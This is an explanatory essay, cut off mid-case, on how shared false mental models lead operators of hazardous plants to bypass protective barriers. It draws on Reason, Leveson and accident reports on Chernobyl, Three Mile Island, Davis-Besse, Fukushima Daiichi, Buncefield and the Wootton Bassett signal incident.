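# Shared false mental models that lead operators to disable protective barriers in complex systems

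## What is a shared false mental model, and what counts as disabling a barrier?

A crew or organisation has a shared false mental model when its members have the same wrong understanding of how a system behaves. In hazardous industries such as chemical processing, aviation and nuclear power, this can lead competent people to switch off, isolate or weaken the equipment that protects them, because they believe it is doing nothing useful at that moment. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason interprets the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident this way, writing that the operators shut down one safety system after another "in apparent ignorance of the basic physics of the reactor". Psychologists who study the problem ask how teams come to understand their work alike, while safety engineers ask how a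 hazard gets past the protection against it.

### Agreement and accuracy

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what an action will do. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, use an older definition by Rouse and Morris, in which the picture also covers what the system is for and why it is in its present state. The picture can be sketchy; most drivers can predict well what the brake pedal will do but could not draw the hydraulics behind it.

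A mental model can also be wrong and still work well enough for everyday use. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people about their thermostats and described two theories of how the device works. In the feedback theory, which is correct, the thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it. In the valve theory, the dial works like the knob on a gas burner, and turning it further produces more heat. Someone who holds the valve theory may set the dial to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster, but an ordinary on-off furnace will run no harder than it would at 20. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory. The room gets warm either way, so everyday use gives them little evidence that they are wrong.

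Later British work is more mixed. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* also found people with inaccurate models of their heating, but of Kempton's two categories, only the feedback theory clearly fitted. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined a year of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that 49% of the households adjusted them much as a holder of the feedback theory would. Such records show behaviour, so the beliefs behind it have to be inferred. Accident investigators face the same problem when they infer operators' beliefs from their actions.

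A shared mental model is a picture of the system that members of a team hold in common. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, whose scheme Lim and Klein build on, proposed four such models, covering the equipment, the task, how the team works together, and what teammates know and can do. A false belief about a barrier can belong to any of them. For example, a crew may be wrong about a valve or about who is watching it.

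Members of a team can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers distinguish the similarity of their mental models from the models' accuracy. In a study of 71 Singaporean infantry teams, Lim and Klein asked soldiers to rate how closely pairs of statements about their work were related. They measured similarity by how well the soldiers' ratings matched each other, and accuracy by how well they matched the ratings of three army captains. An error that the captains shared with the soldiers would therefore have counted as accurate.

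Theorists expect similar mental models to help a team, because members can anticipate each other and act together when there is no time to talk. The team still coordinates easily when the shared model is wrong, and Lim and Klein expect it to have little conflict while it pursues the wrong priorities. This is a problem when someone is about to disable a barrier, because a colleague's objection may be the last check.

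### Barriers and bypasses

A protective barrier is a device, rule or human check meant to prevent or limit harm from a hazard. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, counts engineered defences such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and control room operators, and procedures as barriers. Many barriers have a threshold, also called a set point or trip point, which is the value at which a device acts or an operator must act. An interlock blocks an action until a safe condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open. A demand is an occasion when the barrier is needed. A spurious trip occurs when the barrier activates but there is no hazard.

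Defence in depth means using several barriers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Reason pictures the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and shift, and an accident can happen when holes in many slices briefly line up. He attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually affect the defences only briefly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers have built into the system, and they can lie dormant for years. For example, an alarm that sounds falsely every week is a latent condition, and an operator who silences it when the danger is real commits an active failure.

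*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that this picture draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. A crew that disables a barrier makes the hole on purpose, and may do so just after the barrier has reacted to something. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) objects more broadly that cheese slices and falling dominoes are easy to grasp but oversimplify how accidents happen.

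Several barriers can also fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Swiss cheese model*, an explanation from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes holes that line up more often in health care than they would if their positions were independent. Suppose two independent barriers each fail on one demand in 100, so that both fail together on one demand in 10,000. If the crew has also disabled both barriers on one demand in 1,000 because of a single mistaken belief, they fail together on about 11 demands in 10,000, and the belief causes ten of those failures.

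Bypassing a barrier means making it ineffective while the system keeps running; some industries call this "isolating" or "inhibiting" it. Examples include pulling a fuse, raising a threshold so far that the system never reaches it, throttling a cooling pump that has started automatically, and ticking off a check that nobody has done. A signed permit may make a bypass legitimate, but the barrier is still ineffective. A device that has worn out has not been bypassed, because no one acted to disable it.

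### The operator as a controller

Leveson treats the operator as one of several human and automatic controllers in a system. A controller needs a goal, a model of the process, and ways to observe and act on it. A thermostat's model may contain only the current temperature, the setpoint and a few rules about how temperature changes. An operator's mental model must contain the same type of information on a larger scale: how the process variables should relate to each other, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another. Feedback from instruments keeps the model up to date.

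In Leveson's account, accidents often occur when the controller's model no longer matches the process. The controller may then give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give a correct one at the wrong time, or stop a correct one too soon or continue it too long. Switching off a barrier when it is actually needed is an unsafe command in this sense, and an operator can decide to do it by reasoning soundly from a wrong model. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies this scheme to AI systems and adds that their human controllers also need a model of how the AI techniques behave.

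Designers also have mental models, and these can be less accurate than the operators' models. A designer forms a model before the plant exists and works with averages, such as the typical closing time of a valve. Operators learn from training based on the designer's model, and then from the plant itself, which differs from the drawings and changes with age. Leveson observes that people consider operators who depart from a procedure to be doing their job if their model is right, but often blame them if it is wrong, even if it was reasonable given the information they had. A departure from procedure alone is therefore poor evidence of a false belief.

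### A slip, a violation or a reasonable mistake

An event log may show that someone turned a bypass key at 02:14, but not whether they meant to turn that key. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, another chapter of *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. A slip is an action that did not go as planned, or a lapse if memory failed. A mistake is an action that went as planned when the plan could not achieve its goal. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods, partly because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been.

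The person may instead have known what the key did and what using it put at risk. In a knowing violation, someone breaks a rule while understanding the protection they are giving up. Reason describes most violations as deliberate but not malevolent, and says their attractions include easier work, saved time and meeting a deadline.

The remaining possibility is an action that would be sensible if the false belief behind it were true. The person meant to turn the key and may even have known that a rule forbade it, but saw no real protection to lose. Existing terms fit this case awkwardly. Reason coined "misvention", short for mistaken circumvention, for breaking a good rule because of a misjudgement, and Chernobyl is his main example. Trevor Kletz, a writer on industrial accidents, holds that many so-called violations are errors of judgement and prefers the word "non-compliance". He argues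 that if operators skip part of a procedure because they are not convinced it is necessary, the accident is due to a lack of training. The act may also break no rule, since a procedure written by someone who shares the crew's false belief may include the instruction to bypass the barrier.

Bypassing a barrier is a knowing violation rather than a reasonable mistake if the person could have said correctly, a minute beforehand, what protection the bypass would remove. After an accident, nobody can ask this under the original conditions, and Leveson warns that hindsight leads people to overrate the role of broken rules. She recommends asking why it made sense for people to act as they did. But almost any act makes sense given some belief, so an investigator needs evidence of the belief apart from the act, such as testimony, training notes or an earlier log entry.

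### Four kinds of false belief

The false beliefs that lead people to disable barriers fall into four kinds, according to what the crew has wrong:

- What a limit protects against. The crew knows the threshold and misunderstands the harm it prevents.
- What a switch or setting does. The valve theory of the thermostat belongs here, as does Leveson's example of a pilot who thinks that the aircraft's controls are in one mode after the computer has changed to another.
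- Whether the hazard is present. Automatic controllers can go wrong in the same way: software on the Mars Polar Lander registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines.
- Whether another barrier still works. Before a satellite launch that Leveson analyses, the developers each thought that someone else was testing the software with the actual flight data, and nobody was.

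A hypothetical storage tank can illustrate all four. The tank is 10 metres tall and holds solvent, and a pump raises the level by one metre an hour. A gauge displays the level in the control room and sounds an alarm at 9.2 metres. At 9.5 metres, a separate float switch with its own wiring closes the inlet valve and stops the pump. This high-level cut-off still works if the gauge fails. A key on the control panel bypasses the cut-off for maintenance.

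Suppose the crew believes the 9.5-metre limit is there to keep solvent out of a vent filter, which takes a morning to clean. When the cut-off stops a delivery just short of the end, the crew turns the key and fills to 9.9 metres on the gauge, prepared to clean the filter. But the designers left the last half metre because the gauge can read 20 centimetres low. The true level may be 10.1 metres, in which case solvent has already run over the rim.

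A different crew has a horn on the cut-off that keeps sounding for no reason. To silence it, they turn the key to "test", which disconnects both the horn and the valve. Everyone on the shift thinks it disconnects only the horn, so they sincerely believe that the cut-off was on all night. In the other versions of the story, the crew knows that the cut-off is off but thinks that little or nothing depends on it.

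A bypass can look like careful work if the crew wrongly believes that other barriers are working. Suppose the float switch needs repair, and a supervisor signs a permit to bypass it for one shift. The permit relies on the gauge alarm and an outside operator's hourly check of the tank. But a technician muted the alarm last week, and the outside operator has stopped making the hourly checks because the control room has a gauge. A colleague who asked whether it was safe to continue would be told about the two other barriers and would probably be satisfied.

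Now suppose the cut-off stops the pump while the gauge shows 7 metres. The float switch has tripped falsely twice this month, so the crew assumes this trip is false too, turns the key to bypass the cut-off and restarts the pump. But the gauge stuck at 7 metres that afternoon. The level is actually 9.5 metres, and the tank will overflow in half an hour. A false belief about an instrument has led to a false belief about the hazard, and real cases can mix these kinds of belief in the same way. The stuck gauge had also stopped the 9.2-metre alarm from working, so once the crew bypassed the cut-off, no automatic protection against an overflow remained.

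## What happens when operators misunderstand what a limit protects against?

Operators can work within a limit for years and know only part of the reason for it. In the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi, crews reduced or switched off a protection with a particular limit in mind. The Chernobyl crew did not know how much depended on its limit, while the Three Mile Island crew guarded its limit at the expense of something more important. The Fukushima operators understood their limit correctly, but a false belief about whether a cooling system was running formed later.

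### Chernobyl: the reactivity margin

The fourth reactor at the Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during an electrical test. If the plant lost outside power, the cooling pumps would have no electricity until diesel generators got up to speed, which took over 60 seconds according to *Chernobyl* (Macleod, 2016). The staff were testing whether a turbine could power the pumps during that gap as it coasted to a stop.

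The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which cooling water boils in tubes that pass through a stack of graphite blocks. Its operators controlled the chain reaction with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. Pushing a rod in lowers reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, and pulling one out raises it. The operating reactivity margin is the extra reactivity the core would gain if the operators pulled out every rod. It is counted in standard rods, so a margin of 15 means the rods still in the core absorb roughly as much as 15 standard ones would.

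According to a chronology of the Chernobyl accident in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor with a margin below 26 rods, and had to shut it down at 15. But the control room had no dial for the margin. A computer some 50 metres from the control console calculated it from about 4,000 measurements, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The system was meant to guide operators when the reactor was running steadily. If the power was changing, the result was out of date by the time it arrived.

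The core was 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across, so large that the chain reaction in one part had little effect on distant parts. Operators had to even out the power by moving rods, so they needed enough rods in the core to do this. They thought this was why the margin had a lower limit. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which wrote the 1992 report for the IAEA, found that the operators did not know the limit's wider significance for safety.

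The operators' reason was real, but a low margin also made the reactor less stable. Water absorbs more neutrons than steam, so when more of the water in an RBMK boiled, the chain reaction could speed up and boil even more. Having fewer rods in the core made this feedback stronger.

A low margin also weakened the emergency shutdown, which drove the rods into the core. A rod already partway in could start reducing the power at once, but a fully withdrawn rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in and could at first increase the power in the bottom of the core. A length of graphite hung below the rod's absorbing section. When the rod was fully up, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down at 0.4 metres a second, the graphite took about three seconds to push this water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water,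 so the chain reaction in the bottom of the core grew.

Someone who knew only about the power distribution would expect a low margin to make the reactor hard to control, but would still expect the emergency button to stop it.

The plant's operating procedures, as well as the crew's actions that night, are evidence that operators held this belief. A Soviet state commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, whose report INSAG printed as an annex, found that the procedures treated the margin as a means of controlling the power distribution and omitted it from the list of important parameters that operators had to control at all power levels. A design document allowed the reactor to run below the minimum margin for up to three days if the chief engineer agreed, though never below 10 rods.

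Soviet experts described the rule differently after the accident. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which INSAG based on their presentations, states that regulations required at least 30 rods in the core, both to shape the power distribution and to keep the emergency shutdown effective. The operators would have had much less excuse if their documents had given that second purpose.

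The problem with the rods came to light at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the RBMK's chief design organisation told the other plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. It never imposed the limit. The Shteynberg commission said that nobody explained the danger to plant staff, who had "no idea" that the margin determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. INSAG wrote more cautiously that the operators "seemed not to be aware" of the margin's effect on the reactor's stability.

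On 25 April, the day before the accident, the crew was lowering the reactor's power for the test. When a reactor's power is cut, xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core, and operators pull out rods to compensate. According to the Shteynberg commission, the margin was at or below 15 rods from about 07:00 to 13:30, and the staff deliberately kept the reactor running. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, disputes this in an article in Nuclear Engineering International. He writes that the computer's lowest figure, 13.2 rods, left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, so the true margin was at least 15. The commission also mentions a note in the operating log about the faulty calculation.

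The margin had recovered to 26 rods by 23:10, when the crew resumed the power reduction after a long delay that grid controllers had requested. At 00:28 the reactor's heat output suddenly fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less, for reasons that investigators could not establish. The crew pulled out more rods to raise the power, but xenon was still building up, and they reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Engineers later used data recorded at 01:22:30 to calculate a margin of eight rods, a figure nobody in the control room had. INSAG thought the operator likely did not know the margin during the critical part of the test, but probably realised it was falling.

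At 01:23:04 the crew cut off the steam to the turbine, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds after that, instruments registered a rapid rise in power, and the reactor exploded within moments. INSAG was not certain what started the surge, but judged that the movement of the withdrawn rods into the core was probably decisive. It added that the rods' position would have compromised the emergency shutdown even if their design had been sound. The crew had bypassed the shutdown system by pulling out the rods, without using any of the system's own switches.

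### Which blocked protections mattered at Chernobyl?

The crew also blocked other protections, which received most of the attention in 1986. INSAG's first report, based on the Soviet delegation's account, stated that the operators "deliberately and in violation of rules" withdrew most of the rods and switched off important safety systems. INSAG reexamined each system in 1992.

The emergency core cooling system injects water into the reactor if a large pipe breaks. The crew closed its valves by hand at 14:00 on 25 April, as the test programme required, to keep it from sending water into the circuit. INSAG had called this a violation, but by 1992 it accepted that the rules allowed the crew to disable the system with the chief engineer's approval, which he had given. The Shteynberg commission still called it a violation. It found that one section of the operating procedures required the system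 to be ready, while another document let the chief engineer switch it off.

Both bodies concluded that the isolation had no effect on the accident, and the commission noted that the plant's records contained no signal to start the system. Dyatlov argues that the system could not have limited the damage either, because the explosion destroyed it and left no fuel channels to cool. INSAG did object to how long the system was out of use. Because of the grid controller's request, the reactor ran without it for about 11 hours, mostly at half power, which the test plan had not included. INSAG concluded that disabling protection was treated "rather lightly", both by the operators and in the procedures. This is evidence of a general attitude, but it does not show what anyone believed about emergency cooling.

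A separate circuit, the turbine trip, shut the reactor down if both of its turbines stopped. One turbine was already off, the test would stop the other, and the crew blocked the circuit at 00:43. In 1986 INSAG wrote that this trip would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it had learned that normal procedures required the block at such low power. It also knew about the flaw in the control rods, which the trip would have driven into the core just as the emergency shutdown button did. If the crew had left the circuit on, the reactor might have exploded about half a minute earlier, at the start of the test.

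Accounts differ even on why the crew blocked this trip. According to the chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, they did it so that they could repeat the test. Dyatlov writes that steam pressure was falling, and that one way to stabilise it, cutting off steam to the turbine, would have triggered the trip. The Shteynberg commission links the block to a measurement of the turbine's vibrations. The record of the switch doesn't show which of these reasons the crew had.

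Steam drums separate steam from water before the steam goes to the turbines. The reactor had protection against low water in the drums, with settings at 600 and 1,100 millimetres below the reference level. The crew should have switched to the 600 millimetre setting by hand at low power, but did not. When the power fell, the water dropped past 600 millimetres and the reactor kept running.

The Shteynberg commission counted this as a violation. INSAG's report calls it a technical violation in one passage, but in another states that disabling this trip would have been allowable and did not occur. The report also confuses the water level with a steam pressure setting that the crew changed at 00:36, as the rules permitted. The protection at 1,100 millimetres still worked, and both bodies concluded that the setting did not affect the accident. The commission suspected that from about 00:30 any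 emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, in which case a trip at 600 millimetres might not have helped.

Macleod, relying largely on a book by the Soviet engineer Grigori Medvedev, still repeats the earlier account that most of the reactor's emergency shutdown systems were disabled. The Shteynberg commission found that the staff had left on the reactor's protection against high power and rapid power increases, so James Reason's picture of operators shutting down one safety system after another needs correcting. The operators did not understand some of the reactor's physics, as Reason thought, but this mattered because of where they left the control rods, and the systems they switched off by hand made little or no difference.

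### How far did INSAG revise its verdict?

INSAG moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. The Soviet delegation had not told the 1986 meeting about the fault in the rods, and INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if the delegation had disclosed it. INSAG also withdrew the claim that safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. It had based that claim on what Soviet experts said, but no such rule existed before the accident.

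INSAG still held that the operators had broken the rule on the margin, and it criticized most strongly their decision to change the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. They knew that the reactor was in a very different condition from the one intended for the test. A false belief about the margin can explain why they expected the emergency shutdown to work, but not why they went ahead with a test in conditions that nobody had reviewed.

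Dyatlov was in the control room when the reactor exploded, but he had a strong interest in how people explained the accident. He had drawn up the test programme. He suffered burns and a heavy dose of radiation, and then went to prison until the authorities released him on health grounds in October 1990. He concludes that the design was the "sole reason" for the accident. This goes further than INSAG, which faulted the design but also the operators' actions and the Soviet system for regulating nuclear safety.

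Dyatlov is more credible about what the margin meant, because the written procedures support him. He recalls that the authorities added the limits after an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, and that staff at Chernobyl and other RBMK plants understood them as a way to control the power distribution. INSAG found separately that the Chernobyl staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident that led to the limits.

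Dyatlov also admits that the staff mistakenly overlooked the margin's fall below 15 rods, though he is not certain that it was still that low when the operator pressed the button. He denies that they took the limit lightly, since losing control of the power distribution could itself cause a major accident. In his telling, the operators lost track of the margin because the computer needed about five minutes for each measurement and was useless while conditions were changing. The false belief about the limit's purpose and the poor instrument probably reinforced each other. An operator who knew that the emergency shutdown depended on the margin would have had a much better reason to stop when he could not find out what it was.

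### Three Mile Island: the pressuriser

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, seven years earlier, the operators had taken their limit more seriously than the situation called for. The plant had a pressurised water reactor, in which the water around the core is under such high pressure that it does not normally boil. A tank connected to the cooling circuit, called the pressuriser, keeps the pressure steady. It holds water with a cushion of steam on top. Steam can expand and contract, but water hardly can, so if water fills the tank completely, a small change in temperature can cause a sharp jump in pressure. Operators call filling the tank "going solid", and their training taught them to avoid it. This was a sensible rule in normal operation because it protected the pipes and valves.

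The operators also used the pressuriser to judge how much water was in the circuit. No instrument showed the water level over the core, but the pressuriser was normally the only part of the circuit that was not full, so a leak from a pipe would lower its level. The crew therefore took a high level to mean that the core had plenty of water, and a very high level to mean that the circuit was close to going solid.

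This reasoning fails if the leak is at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escapes there, the pressure falls, and hot water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil. The new steam takes up space and pushes water into the pressuriser, so the level there rises even though the circuit is losing water.

The official account in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* begins at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators started to fail with the reactor at 97% power. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and a lamp in the control room gave the impression that it had shut.

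After about two minutes, the falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps, which sent around 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the circuit. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and a few minutes later the operator Edward Frederick turned off one of the pumps and throttled the flow from the other to less than a tenth of that rate. He later testified that the rapid rise made him think there was too much injection and that the system would soon go solid.

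Coolant kept escaping through the valve for over two hours before the operators closed a second valve behind it. By then the upper part of the core was no longer under water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators' training was "deficient and left them unprepared" for the accident. It concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Part of the problem was that the training simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, so operators could complete their training without ever seeing the two readings move in opposite directions.

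The inspection office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in August 1979 that the plant's equipment and emergency procedures could have prevented the serious damage if the staff had let them work as planned. In January 1980, a special inquiry that the NRC had commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin gave more weight to poor training, unclear procedures and misleading instruments. Neither disputed that the operators cut back the injection or that this was a mistake.

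Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators had learned the wrong thing, rather than too little. In its account, they had been trained to cut the injection when they saw these symptoms, and bad guidance in the procedures made matters worse. The article also alleges that investigators understood this and deliberately avoided the issue, which is hard to reconcile with the President's Commission's open criticism of both the training and the procedures. But the distinction between missing and harmful training is important, because an operator who has learned that a full pressuriser is the danger will confidently shut off the water, while one who has never learned to diagnose a leak may hesitate.

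The belief is better documented here than at Chernobyl, where the operator and the foreman at the controls both died soon afterwards. Frederick was able to explain his decision. He testified after the accident, when he had every reason to justify himself, but another crew had already made the same decision, which lends his account some support.

### Davis-Besse: the same belief at another plant

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve on the pressuriser stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor of the same make. Pressure fell, emergency injection started, and the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators stopped the injection, apparently because they were watching the level. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and closed another valve to stop the leak.

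The plant suffered no serious damage. It was new and had been running at only 9% power, so its fuel gave off far less heat after shutdown than the fuel at Three Mile Island did. The crew also found the leak much sooner. But they had started with the same false mental model, which makes it hard to attribute the later accident to one operator's poor judgement. The two crews worked for different companies in different states, but they shared the manufacturer's design and the guidance and training that came with it.

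Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised the danger at the time. In November 1977 one of them, Joseph Kelly, proposed telling operators not to stop the injection based on the pressuriser level alone, but to check that the pressure was recovering too. Bert Dunn, who worked on emergency cooling, warned in a memo in February 1978 that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The President's Commission found that neither the company nor the NRC passed the correct instructions on to the plants before March 1979.

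Two crews are too few to show how common the belief was among operators of these reactors, and the Davis-Besse operators did eventually realise their mistake. But the error at Three Mile Island was predictable, because an engineer had predicted it in writing from a real event.

### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1: the cooling rate

Operators also have to limit how quickly a reactor cools. If the inside of its thick steel vessel cools much faster than the outside, the temperature difference stresses the metal. At unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the limit was 55°C per hour.

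Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool the reactor when its steam can no longer flow to the turbine. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a large tank of cold water, condenses, and runs back into the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank gradually heats up and boils, and the steam escapes through vents in the outside wall. The system needs no pumps, but someone has to make sure its valves are open.

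On 11 March 2011 an earthquake shut down the reactor, and both condensers started automatically at 14:52. They cooled it so quickly that the operators stopped them about 11 minutes later. The operators then used only one condenser, opening and closing a valve to control the pressure. The operating procedure required them to keep the cooling rate below 55°C per hour. A government committee chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, which published its findings in 2011 and 2012, accepted that they had stopped the condensers for this reason.

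If so, the operators understood what the limit protected. They still had electricity and could restart the condenser from the control room whenever they needed to. About half an hour later, the tsunami flooded the plant's power supplies while the valve happened to be closed.

In 2012, a separate commission appointed by the Japanese parliament gave a different reason for the stop. Based on interviews with operators, it reported that they had stopped the condensers to check whether a leak was causing the rapid fall in pressure. The commission thought the earthquake might have broken a small pipe in unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but the Hatamura committee found no evidence of damage that would have stopped the condensers from working. In 2014, Japan's new nuclear regulator also concluded against a leak caused by the earthquake. In both accounts, the operators stopped the condensers for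 a considered reason and expected to be able to use them again.

After the tsunami, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and his staff at the emergency headquarters wrongly thought that the condenser was still cooling the reactor. They were in a different building from the control room. The valve was closed, and the loss of control power had also triggered a safety feature that closes the condensers' valves in case a pipe has broken. The Hatamura committee argued that people who knew about this feature should have suspected that the condensers had stopped. But the instruments were not working, and none of the operators on duty had used the condensers in a real event before that day.

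Some battery power returned at about 18:18, and the operators saw from the indicator lamps that two of the valves were closed. They opened them and saw steam coming from the vents, but it soon stopped. They feared that the tank had run out of water and that a damaged tube could then let radioactive steam escape outdoors, so they closed a valve again at 18:25. This second stop fits the pattern of a false belief much better than the first, because an inspection that October found the tank still about 65% full. Closing the valve may have made little difference by then, since other valves inside the reactor's containment had probably closed at least partway, and nobody could see their positions.

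The Hatamura committee found that the on-site headquarters did not realise the operators had closed the valve again. Headquarters was still counting on the condenser, which the control room knew was off. In the evening, a water gauge made this worse by wrongly showing that the fuel was still covered. The committee concluded that the mistake about the condenser delayed efforts to pump in water by other means and to release pressure from the containment.

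Yoshida began to doubt that the condenser was working shortly before midnight, when a reading showed that the containment pressure was far too high. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later calculated that fuel damage had begun about five hours earlier.

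## What happens when operators misjudge a switch, a setting or the hazard itself?

People may also disable a protection because they are wrong about what a lever or valve does, or about whether there is danger. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a contractor's staff apparently did not know that a safety switch needed a padlock to work. On a steam train near Wootton Bassett, the crew opened a valve to release the brakes that one safety system had applied, and disconnected a second system. At a sterilisation plant in California, staff skipped the step that cleared explosive gas from a chamber because they believed the chamber contained none.

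### Buncefield: the padlock

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, in Hertfordshire. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which together regulate major hazard sites in England as the Competent Authority, investigated for over four years. Their report, *Buncefield*, attributes the overflow to two instruments that failed on the same night.

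Tank 912 held 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and set off alarms at three heights. If the petrol rose past all three, a separate device called the independent high-level switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The screen showed a constant level while petrol kept arriving at over 500,000 litres an hour. The three alarms depended on the gauge's reading, so none of them sounded, and the control room staff were used to waiting for an alarm before they acted. By the time petrol began to spill at 05:37, the tank had taken in at least 1.2 million litres, about a fifth of its capacity, that did not appear on the screen. The independent switch should have stopped the delivery before then.

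Staff knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck at least 14 times since the tank came back into service in August, and they could usually free it by winding its float to the top and letting it down again. They had called out the maintenance contractor four times. But nothing in the control room showed that the switch was out of action.

TAV Engineering made the switch, and the contractor Motherwell Control Systems ordered it for the depot. It went into service on tank 912 in July 2004. A magnet inside the switch rose if the petrol got too high, and the switch tripped when the magnet came level with an electrical contact. A technician could test the switch without filling the tank by lifting a lever on the outside, which also lifted the magnet.

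After a test, the technician had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because nothing else held it in place. Without the padlock, the lever could drop, and the magnet then could not reach the contact however high the petrol rose.

According to the Competent Authority, nobody at Motherwell appears to have known that the padlock was critical to safety. The company's staff seem to have thought it was only there to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, the lever was left either down or loose, so that it could fall. A technician could therefore lift the lever, see the switch trip correctly, and leave it unable to trip again.

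The belief would have been almost right for an earlier model. In TAV's first testable switch, from 1987, the technician turned a small plate out of a notch to test the switch and then turned it back. The notch held the plate in place, and the padlock only made it more secure. In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with the larger lever and left out the notch. The padlock now kept the switch working, but TAV still described it in its documents as a security feature and told users to relock the lever after a test without explaining that the switch depended on the padlock.

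A different choice of contacts would have exposed the mistake. TAV offered the switch with two types of contacts. With the type TAV intended for alarms, lowering the lever set off the alarm. Motherwell ordered the other type, which was more flexible but gave no signal when the lever was down. TAV did not question the order. It had checked that the new design did everything the old one did, but not what would happen if someone left off the padlock.

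### How widely did people share the belief about the padlock?

Many other users of these switches also thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Because they considered their sites secure, they did not fit it until they received a warning after the explosion. This is better evidence of a shared false belief than anything known about the individual technicians, because people at separate companies are unlikely to have been careless in the same way by chance. They had all read, or could have read, the same misleading description.

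There is less evidence about Buncefield's own staff. The Competent Authority concludes that those who installed and operated the switch did not fully understand how it worked or what the padlock did, but it attributes the anti-tampering belief only to Motherwell. Some site staff had no confidence in the new switch, even though it had passed its tests. They may have relied on it less than its designers intended, but their doubts do not show that they knew its lever was in the wrong position.

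The courts ordered the five companies convicted over the accident to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The judge who sentenced them spoke of slackness, inefficiency and a more or less complacent attitude to safety. His description is compatible with a false belief about the padlock. The Competent Authority thought Motherwell should have been able to rely on TAV for the information, but that Motherwell's experienced staff should have known better anyway.

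At Buncefield, unlike in the nuclear accidents, nobody decided to do without the protection. The technicians tested the switch because they wanted it to work. In the storage tank example, a crew turned a key to silence a horn and did not realise that this also disconnected a valve. The Buncefield technicians knew even less about what they had done, since they thought they had disconnected nothing.

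### Wootton Bassett: the isolating valve

At about 17:25 on 7 March 2015, a steam locomotive called Tangmere, pulling 13 coaches from Bristol towards Southend, passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire. It stopped 550 metres further on, across a junction on the main line. A passenger train from Swansea to London had gone through the junction about 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the signal. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The fullest account is *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

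Tangmere was built in 1947 but had two modern protection systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches certain speed restrictions or a signal at caution or red. The driver has to acknowledge the warning by pressing a button, within 2.7 seconds on Tangmere. Otherwise AWS applies the brakes and keeps them on for at least 59 seconds after the driver presses the button.

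AWS does not apply the brakes if the driver presses the button but fails to slow down. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was introduced for this reason. At signals fitted with it, TPWS applies the brakes if a train passes at red or approaches too fast, whether or not the driver has acknowledged a warning.

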